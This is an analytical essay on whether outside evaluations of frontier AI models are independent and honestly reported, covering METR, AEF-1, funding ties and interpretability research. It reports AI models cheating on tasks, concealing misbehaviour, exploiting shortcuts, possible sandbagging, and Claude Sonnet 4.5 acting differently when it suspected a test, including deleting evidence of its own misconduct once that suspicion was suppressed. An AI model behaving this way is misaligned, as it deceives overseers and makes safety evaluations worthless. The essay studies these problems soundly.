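OpenAI doesn't seem to have overclaimed much in the card. Its boldest statement about testing is that the safeguard tests were "more intensive than for any earlier release", which describes the company's effort but doesn't show that the safeguards work. OpenAI also cautioned that all the evaluations, including those by outside partners, give only a lower bound on what the models can do, and it published unfavorable outside findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Irregular, a security company,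 found that Sol could discover serious unknown flaws in widely used systems, though it still struggled against hardened targets. The most likely mistake is for a reader to confuse the two documents and attribute OpenAI's stronger claim to METR.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and "consistent with"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Near the top of its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company says the model was "tested before release by external evaluators" and names METR and a firm called Frontier Design. In the next sentence, it reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own misalignment audit.

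Anthropic is more specific in the summary of its *System Card* (2026), which says that the model remains far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period. The summary then adds, "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

METR's account of the same work is more limited. METR (2026) called its evaluation preliminary and had ten business days of access and five tasks. It asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions are close to the ones Anthropic had to answer, but METR warned that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not tried to assess the model's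 alignment.

Anthropic's sentence in the system card is defensible, and the company printed METR's summary in the same document, so anyone who reads on will find the limits. But "consistent with" is weak wording, because a test that is too easy to contradict a company's claim will always give results consistent with it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. It couldn't set one and said it would need to develop more hard tasks. METR wrote in the same summary that its results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but they may well have been consistent with a bigger one too.

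The launch post is the better example of overclaiming. A customer who reads only the post learns that outsiders tested the model and, immediately afterwards, that it is Anthropic's best-aligned yet, but not that METR offered no view on alignment. Frontier Design may have looked at something else. Each sentence is true, but together they give a false impression. The case is mild, but it fits what critics describe, because the outsiders' names add credibility to a result that METR, at least, had no part in.

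One critic on LessWrong accuses the labs of "scope control in external evaluations", meaning they decide what outsiders may look at and don't disclose the limits. METR's agreement for its work on Opus 5.5 covered only AI research and development, which fits part of that description. But METR published the limit, and it isn't clear whether METR or the lab wanted it.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied even more on the company, basing its assessment primarily on what Anthropic told it (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR supplemented this with its own tests, again over ten business days.

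The summary for Mythos 5.2 had a different problem. It came out on 9 November but consisted of observations from 23 September. METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR then directed readers to a newer report on Anthropic, for which it had seen much more internal information. A reader who knew only that METR had tested Mythos 5.2 would not guess that METR considered the newer report a better guide.

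### Short windows and late access

Ten business days is longer than the few days some testers said they were getting in the summer of 2026. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators face short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks because they have to stay on good terms with the companies.

Late access makes it harder for a finding to change anything. Lucas Sato, answering questions about METR's report on GPT-5, said METR had shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. METR published the final version on 7 August, the day OpenAI released the model. If the interim report had contained bad news, OpenAI would have had less than a week to act on it before the release. Earlier access also has a drawback, as Mythos 5.2 shows, because the company may keep changing the model after the tester examines a snapshot.

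Cost also limits the tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. Doing so responsibly would have meant buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

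These limits matter because a tester with a small budget will usually underestimate the model. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on outside testing cites a cyber evaluation by the UK institute, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget the institute tried. OpenAI concluded that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under a particular budget and setup, not as a ceiling.

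In its guidance, which is mostly about what a good report contains, OpenAI asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the exact system and safeguards, the budget, the methods used to get the best performance from the model, and how they checked for distortions. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 after human review found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead its developers to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test.

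OpenAI published this two months before the testers' complaints appeared in Axios, and it answers them only in part. OpenAI does offer deeper access, including instructions for getting the most out of its models, and METR and Apollo have been able to read the models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. But OpenAI doesn't promise how many days testers will get, how early they will get them, or whether they will have to share a capped connection. A tester who has three days and follows the advice will honestly report a lower bound, but the advice doesn't give them more time.

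The guidance also makes the evaluator responsible for most of the disclosure. OpenAI sets no matching standard for how a company announces that outsiders tested its model. In its summaries of the SecureBio and Irregular tests, OpenAI gave the scores and some details of the setups, but not how long either group had. METR already describes its time and access near the top of its reports on Anthropic's models. Labs could remove much of the ambiguity by adding a sentence with the same information wherever they mention an outside test, including in launch posts.

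### Overclaiming by evaluators

*Audit Cards* (2025) analysed existing evaluation reports and found that most of the reports themselves omitted crucial facts, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. Without those facts, a reader can't tell a thorough examination from a quick look, whatever the company says about it.

METR's 2026 reports are much better than that. Several open with a note on independence, and METR tells readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol report not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR is also willing to disagree in public. METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion.

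Even so, METR sometimes offers more reassurance than its evidence supports. Its web page on Mythos 5.1 describes the work as an "independent, predeployment evaluation", although most of the evidence came from Anthropic. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it had focused on capabilities rather than alignment, but it still drew an encouraging conclusion about alignment. The model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had caught it and told METR. METR called this "a reassuring sign", reasoning that a company that notices such behaviour would probably notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

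The Hugging Face break-in in July doesn't refute METR, which had said that OpenAI would probably detect serious misalignment, not that it could contain every model. The inference was shaky for a different reason, which METR gave in the same report. A model that learned to hide its misbehaviour would look better in testing, and an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish whether this is happening. An official who remembered only the word "reassuring" would have missed this caveat, which was more important.

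### Misreading by the press

Journalists have made mistakes that neither the companies nor the evaluators prompted. METR produced three numbers for Sol and trusted none of them, but R&D World reported that Sol's cheating was so bad that METR "could not produce a number". eWeek (2026) correctly gave both the 11.3-hour and the 270-hour figures and explained why they differed.

A small website did a worse job of reporting METR's March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised parts of the analysis but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The site's headline was *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*, and the article mentioned only further down that METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk.

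Neither mistake made a model sound safer than the evaluator had found it, which counts somewhat against the charge of safety-washing. But two articles are a tiny sample, and errors that make a model sound safer are harder to catch. An article that says only that outside experts tested a model before its release can give that impression without containing a mistake anyone could correct.

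## Are the evaluators independent of the companies they test?

People give an outside test more weight than a lab's own because they assume the tester gains nothing from a good result. Whether that is true depends on who pays the evaluator, who supplies the models, who can end the arrangement, where the staff have worked or hope to work, and who their friends are. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it could not do most of its assessments without their cooperation.

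Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. It defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can arrange its finances to meet this standard, but operational independence is much harder for anyone who studies unreleased models, because only the developer has them.

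### Who pays

METR refuses money from frontier labs and donations that their employees make or direct. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is another of the evaluators that Alfour criticises. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

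No lab pays METR's staff, so no lab can threaten their salaries. METR has raised large sums elsewhere. In 2024 a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation, raised about $38 million for a project on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

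Evaluators can still receive lab money indirectly. METR's public notice about donations covers lab employees but doesn't mention investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Other evaluators are closer to this kind of money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan's larger point is that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies listing on the stock market. Donors who own part of a lab have more to give away when the lab does well.

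It is hard to say how much funders' financial interests matter. A funder who spends a fortune on AI safety presumably wants to hear about dangers, perhaps more than most investors do. But some of the field's funders could lose a great deal of money if an evaluator advised stopping a lab's next training run, and readers ought to know when that is so. Epoch AI's *Funders* is a useful model. The nonprofit, which studies trends in AI, gives the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR's list of supporters gives names without amounts, so a reader can't tell a major backer from a minor one.

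Unlike METR, Apollo Research asks its clients to pay. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the group generally requests fair market value for its work because it wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from the organisations it tests. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules address the most obvious forms of bribery, but they don't remove an evaluator's ordinary commercial interest in being hired again.

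AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, sides with METR. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes someone on X asking Brundage whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit. Brundage answered that AVERI had done the work unpaid, and cited its rule against accepting money from frontier labs or the people who run them.

The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that Accenture would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic conceded that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is paying for the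 work directly while saying that pooled or government money would be better, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it may meet the financial half of Anthropic's standard for independence. It seems less likely to meet the operational half. Its own staff rely on Claude Code and it helps other businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to hope that Anthropic's products turn out to be safe.

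### Free tokens

METR and AVERI refuse cash from the labs but accept free use of the models they study. METR describes its free tokens as "significant", and AVERI takes credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. In 2024 METR said the labs had already given it compute credits and some non-public access.

Labs sell tokens, so the free tokens they give METR are worth money. Using them to test the supplier's own models seems unobjectionable, since the tokens then cover only the test. But METR also uses them for research and engineering, which is closer to a contribution towards its running costs.

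METR could probably give up the free tokens. Several competing companies supply them, and with $71 million in new commitments METR could buy a good deal of ordinary model use. Publishing what each company's free tokens would have cost at list price would be simple, and would let readers see whether the sums are trivial or comparable to METR's largest donations.

### Who can end the arrangement

However they are funded, evaluators need access to models that only the labs have. Labs decide whom to invite, so a lab that disliked an evaluator's last report could retaliate quietly by not inviting that evaluator again. Barnes discussed METR's dependence on the labs' goodwill in her interview with 80,000 Hours, and Lawrence Chan made a similar point to Axios about testers in general. The UK institute is publicly funded, but it too relies on labs volunteering their models.

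Labs that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 have pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. They can't easily go back to using no outsiders, but they can still favour some over others. Anthropic has picked METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and says it is talking to several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Access also limits what evaluators may say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the group sorts information into six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also bars staff from commenting on labs on the basis of non-public information.

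No lab would share much without confidentiality rules, and a careless remark could help an attacker. But the rules also leave the people who know most about a lab among the least free to talk about it, so METR's silence about a company is poor evidence that all is well there.

### Staff and friends

Evaluators hire people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked at frontier labs. Barnes, who came from OpenAI, has written that she sold her OpenAI equity to limit conflicts of interest, and that she had signed an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. Selling the shares removed a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The clause was a different problem, because it came from the lab and concerned what a future evaluator could say about it.

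METR tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and disclose the rest in its reports. Under its written policy, staff should list every potential conflict and each person's part in the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Friendships are harder to deal with than equity, which staff can sell. They needn't lead anyone to falsify a result, but they might make an evaluator slower to suspect bad faith, or more willing to accept an informal explanation where a stranger would have asked for a written one. On the other hand, a friend inside a lab may mention a problem that a stranger would never hear about.

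### Gyges's case against METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that embedded evaluators such as METR would get employee-like access. He cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, is far too small to watch it, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke.

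METR's publications support most of the factual claims behind this charge that they cover. Gyges says that METR accepts tokens and has about 35 employees. METR confirms that it accepts tokens, and its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. Gyges's joke that METR might not have enough relevant people for a poker game is an exaggeration, unless very few of those 25 work on evaluations. But METR's staff is tiny compared with Anthropic's thousands of employees.

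The evidence about funding is less clear. Gyges points out that METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded, and that Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. METR's own history confirms that it spun out of the centre in 2023. Gyges also says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits there is no proof. METR names neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but its list ends with "many others", so either could still be a funder. Even if Gyges is right, $10 million is about a seventh of what METR raised in half a year, so METR could survive losing it.

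Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. Gyges argues that an accountant would have to withdraw from an audit if they or their managers had comparable ties to the client. METR's admission about social ties makes this a fair question. The charge is that METR couldn't meet an auditor's standard, not that it got an assessment wrong. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. METR could easily afford this, and outsiders would learn more from the review than from either side's assurances.

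Gyges is most persuasive in criticizing Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and a supervisor's findings can lead to penalties. METR has real power because it can publish, but Anthropic can dismiss it. Gyges points out that Anthropic could have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers. Gyges also calls the comparison a deliberate attempt to undermine regulation, but the facts about METR don't support that claim, since Amodei could have chosen a flattering analogy without any such plan.

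### What AEF-1 asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard for evaluators, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum now has twelve members. In a September 2026 open letter, it also asked labs to embed evaluators who are meaningfully independent.

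Under section 2.2 of the AEF-1 standard, an evaluation doesn't comply if the company whose system is being tested has exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. A checklist prompts for particular conflicts, such as a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator, or evaluation staff who also work for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator that discloses such a conflict can still comply with that section.

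The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubted in November that the forum's members were independent to begin with. He mapped the links among these members, AI companies and charities, and found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of the evaluator Guidelight, for instance, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on donations from oil investors.

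The map shows that the links exist, but not how strong they are. A job someone left years ago and a donor's current shareholding both appear as connections, although the shareholding gives a much stronger reason for bias. Bak-Coleman expects the objection that former lab employees have sold their shares or turned against their old employers, and replies that his argument is about the structure and the appearance of independence. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't use the map to decide which evaluations to distrust.

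In December he turned to the standard itself. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, is more useful because it deals with specific rules and cases. He finds five gaps:

- The employment question covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- The ban on control applies to the company being tested, so a competitor could control the evaluator as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake the competitor held.
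- The rules are soft on family, friends and colleagues. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, evaluates it and accepts a lucrative job there, and no specific question in the checklist catches any of it.
- Nothing in the standard deals with an evaluator's fear of losing future access.
- Donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

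His examples of the employment gap are real. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to a METR report on risks at several companies, including OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. In another case, one of METR's evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing how far AI had accelerated research there. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which doesn't cover job talks.

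Bak-Coleman knows about those job talks because METR disclosed them in the same report. METR's own policy revealed the conflict, which the AEF-1 checklist had missed. This reflects well on METR but badly on AEF-1, since another organisation could comply with the standard without disclosing such a conflict. Readers can also ask why the evaluator in those talks stayed on the assessment.

The gap on competitors could matter soon. In November 2026, OpenAI chose the interpretability startup Goodfire as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake.

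Three of the gaps look easy to fix by copying rules from other fields. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests that arose within the previous 48 months. American cardiology associations count ties to makers of competing products, and panel members with such ties may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. The forum could also ask donors about their stakes in AI companies. Fear of losing future access is different, because an honest evaluator would have to disclose it in every report.

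### Disclosure or exclusion?

Evaluators can reply that strict independence rules would leave hardly anyone to do the work. Few people know how to test a frontier model, including how to tell when it is behaving well only because it has noticed the test, and many of those who aren't already evaluators work at labs. Barnes has written that when she hires, she keeps track of whether she is pulling people away from other good work, which suggests that qualified people are scarce. On this view, it is better to let experts with ties take part and disclose those ties to readers.

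Gyges's demands conflict here. If METR has too few people, a rule barring everyone with a close tie to Anthropic would leave it with fewer. Accountancy can maintain its rules because it trains many accountants, and another firm can usually replace one that has to withdraw.

But the shortage is a better reason to let people with conflicts of interest run experiments than to let them write conclusions. The cardiologists' rule separates these roles, and evaluators could do the same. Someone who has just left OpenAI may be the best person to spot a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, but a colleague with no such history could decide how seriously the report should take it. Even a group of 35 could manage that for most assessments. Disclosure also helps only if readers see it, and a minister who has only heard that outsiders tested the model won't know about a conflict listed in an appendix.

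### Does dependence change the findings?

METR's record contains some evidence against the crudest form of bias. When METR criticised Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research in May 2026, it released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how the review had gone and what had changed between the versions. Anthropic still gave METR access to Claude Opus 5.5 that September and began to give it employee-like access in October, so the unfavourable review evidently didn't end the relationship.

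One such episode can't rule out subtler effects, such as METR choosing not to press a question or slightly softening a draft. Detecting those would take a second opinion from someone with the same information and no relationship with the company to protect. Economists have had that kind of evidence in another field for over a decade.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory hires and pays the auditor. There were safeguards on paper: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years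 in a row. The system was widely thought not to work. On average, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper readings would usually have cost, so some auditors were presumably making readings up.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories, which were all those eligible for such audits in two heavily polluted regions. They put half, chosen at random, under new rules:

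1. The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent technical teams made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those repeat visits showed them to be.

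Towards the end, the same technical teams also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from pipes and chimneys in both groups.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits reported pollution within the legal limit when the true level was above it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than an implausibly clean result. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

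Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time, and these auditors reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones, so bad character can't explain the difference. The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work, and it didn't need to replace them with more honest people.

### From Gujarat to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and METR differs from the Gujarat auditors in important ways. The labs pay METR no fee, and its donors give it enough money to do the tests properly. It also publishes its reports under its own name and would lose its credibility, which is its main asset, if it were caught biasing a result. A Gujarat auditor's report went to the factory and the regulator, and the regulator barely read it.

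Factories in Gujarat also had power over their auditors because they could choose someone else the next year. Labs have the same power over METR, although METR would lose information and influence rather than income. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Apollo and Accenture are more like the Gujarat auditors than METR is, since they accept payment from the companies they assess. Apollo's rule that its fee can't depend on the result doesn't remove its interest in getting the next contract.

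The experiment also makes pooled funding, a popular remedy, look incomplete. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start, and Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, but the researchers there introduced all four changes together and couldn't separate their effects, apart from some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Nobody knows whether the pool would have achieved much alone. If labs still chose their evaluators, the evaluators would still have to please them, and a fund that the labs' own industry body helped to start might not look very independent.

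Repeat checks may be the easiest safeguard to adopt for capability tests. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of a model, and evaluators would know that this might happen. Outsiders already do something similar after a release, as they did with Meta's cyber tests. A judgement about whether a lab's safety argument is convincing would be much harder to check, because there is no measurement to repeat. A second reviewer with equal access could write an opinion without seeing the first, but the lab would have to let in two groups.

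Random assignment might be harder because so few groups can do this work. A government could still keep a short list of qualified evaluators and choose among them, so that no lab could drop an evaluator it didn't want. The Gujarat experiment doesn't directly address social ties, since it didn't measure or change who knew whom.

A factory in Gujarat could face closure over a bad reading, so it had a strong reason to want a good one. A lab that gets a bad report from METR mostly faces embarrassment. That probably protects METR's findings today, because labs have little to gain by pressuring it. If governments adopt the binding rules that Alfour and PauseAI want, a single test result could decide whether a company may train or sell a model worth billions. Evaluators would then face far more pressure than they have so far, and letting companies pick their own evaluators would be much more dangerous.

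## Does interpretability and other safety research give labs cover?

Interpretability researchers face a milder complaint than evaluators do. Much of their work happens inside the labs, so few people mistake it for an outside check. Critics say that a lab wins admiration and recruits by studying the insides of its models while it keeps releasing models it understands poorly. They also say that interpretability, like a good deal of other safety research, helps the labs build stronger models sooner. Either complaint could be right without the other.

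### Critics inside the field

The pause campaigners have mostly criticized lab leaders and evaluators. The main attacks on interpretability come from people who work on AI safety, although some of them also want AI development to slow down. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, for example, who taught courses on AI safety, wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that he had a feeling that some of the safety research at the big labs exists "to legitimize capability research". He added that this was not entirely specific to interpretability, and he named no lab that had done it.

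Segerie also thought that interpretability gives researchers a false sense of control. He recalled spending five hours on a few small mechanisms and coming away convinced that he understood far more than he did. He complained that colleagues judge interpretability by a more lenient standard than other work. In 2023 other researchers found a way to generate text that broke the safety training of leading models, without explaining anything about how the models work inside. Segerie suspected that the result would have caused much more excitement if it had come from interpretability researchers. His main objection was that the field "implicitly reinforces the narrative that we must build powerful, dangerous AIs" and make them safe afterwards. He would rather wait a couple of decades and then reconsider, which is close to what PauseAI wants.

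Segerie gave some figures on recruitment. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. Interpretability hackathons run by the group Apart Research drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. Someone who had run ARENA replied that the projects were there to teach engineering, and that students chose interpretability because they had spent time around people doing interesting work in it. The figures show that newcomers to AI safety are drawn to interpretability, but not that it draws them to the labs. The labs do hope for recruits, though. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei mentioned open jobs on Anthropic's team.

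In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability based on its results. The field tries to break AI models into parts that people can understand, and they review a decade of this research. One popular method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried another dataset. Google DeepMind spent months partly explaining how a large model did one task, and the explanation was less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

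Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns "roughly nonexistent". They said the attention the field receives should depend on its record, not mainly on the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They are complaining about the field's prestige and don't accuse anyone of deception. They prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once, and which Hendrycks's own group has used extensively.

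### What Amodei promised

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that nobody understands how AI models work. This would be an odd admission from a company that wanted interpretability to hide its ignorance. He hoped for a tool like an MRI scanner that could reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults in a model. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

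If Amodei's essay gives labs cover, it is because the essay is hopeful about interpretability. He argued that people can steer AI progress but can't stop it, and he offered interpretability as one way to steer. A reader who believes that a brain scan for AI is nearly ready may see less need to stop AI development. Amodei also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for. But he did want a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Those disclosures could let outsiders check whether a lab's interpretability work affects its products or only its image.

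Much of the excitement about interpretability comes from sparse autoencoders. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to represent the model's internal activity as a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as hesitation or a particular bridge. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

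A month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from a test of the technique. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples to identify users asking a model for help with something harmful, then tried them on new kinds of request, including unfamiliar tricks for getting round the model's safety training. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's raw internal activity, was nearly perfect. Detectors built from a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples, and those built from about twenty features did noticeably worse than the probe on the new requests. The team gave the technique lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, but still found the features useful for spotting flaws in its datasets.

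Later results have mostly pointed the same way. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial system whose true features they knew, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would judge its work by whether it helped with concrete safety problems. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, was an early champion of complete reverse-engineering. In his introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Wiblin reported that Nanda now thinks that goal is probably dead, after "enormous hype" that took the field from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

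Segerie, by contrast, became more hopeful about the field for a while. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that this was mainly because of sparse autoencoders and that some of the post's claims had become incorrect.

The evidence supports the charge that people admired interpretability more than its results deserved. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars poured in during the good years, and by 2024 and 2025 there was confusion. But a team inside a frontier lab helped deflate the hype. A company that wanted the research only for show would have had little reason to let its staff publish that the field had spent too much on its leading technique. Nobody has shown that the hype made it easier to release a model or get a weak law passed.

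### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the suspiciously good score

Interpretability does more than give a lab cover if it helps the lab learn something important about a model before release. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

Anthropic tests its models on 100 invented scenarios in which an AI system working for a company has a chance to do wrong, such as by destroying evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The perfect score could mean that the model was well behaved, or that it behaved well when it thought it was being tested.

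In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the researchers describe how they tried to separate these explanations:

1. They wrote pairs of short prompts that differed in one idea. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing a simulated test, and the second described it as talking with a user.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity on both and subtracted one from the other. This left a direction in the model's activity that roughly stood for "this is a test".
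3. They ran the scenarios again while pushing the model's activity away from that direction.
4. They repeated this with features from a sparse autoencoder, such as one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", and with ten random features as a control.

Suppressing any of the test-related directions made the model mention tests much less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8–9% at most, while suppressing others left it at or near zero. The random features never caused misbehaviour. In one scenario, the assistant normally refused to delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. After the researchers suppressed the testing direction, it carried out its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, so the model's suspicion that it is being tested may affect its behaviour even when the text shows no sign of that suspicion.

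Anyone reading the transcripts could have seen that Sonnet 4.5 often suspected it was being tested. Without the internal experiment, though, Anthropic would have known much less about how far that suspicion explained the good score, and would have had no direct evidence about suspicion the model didn't mention.

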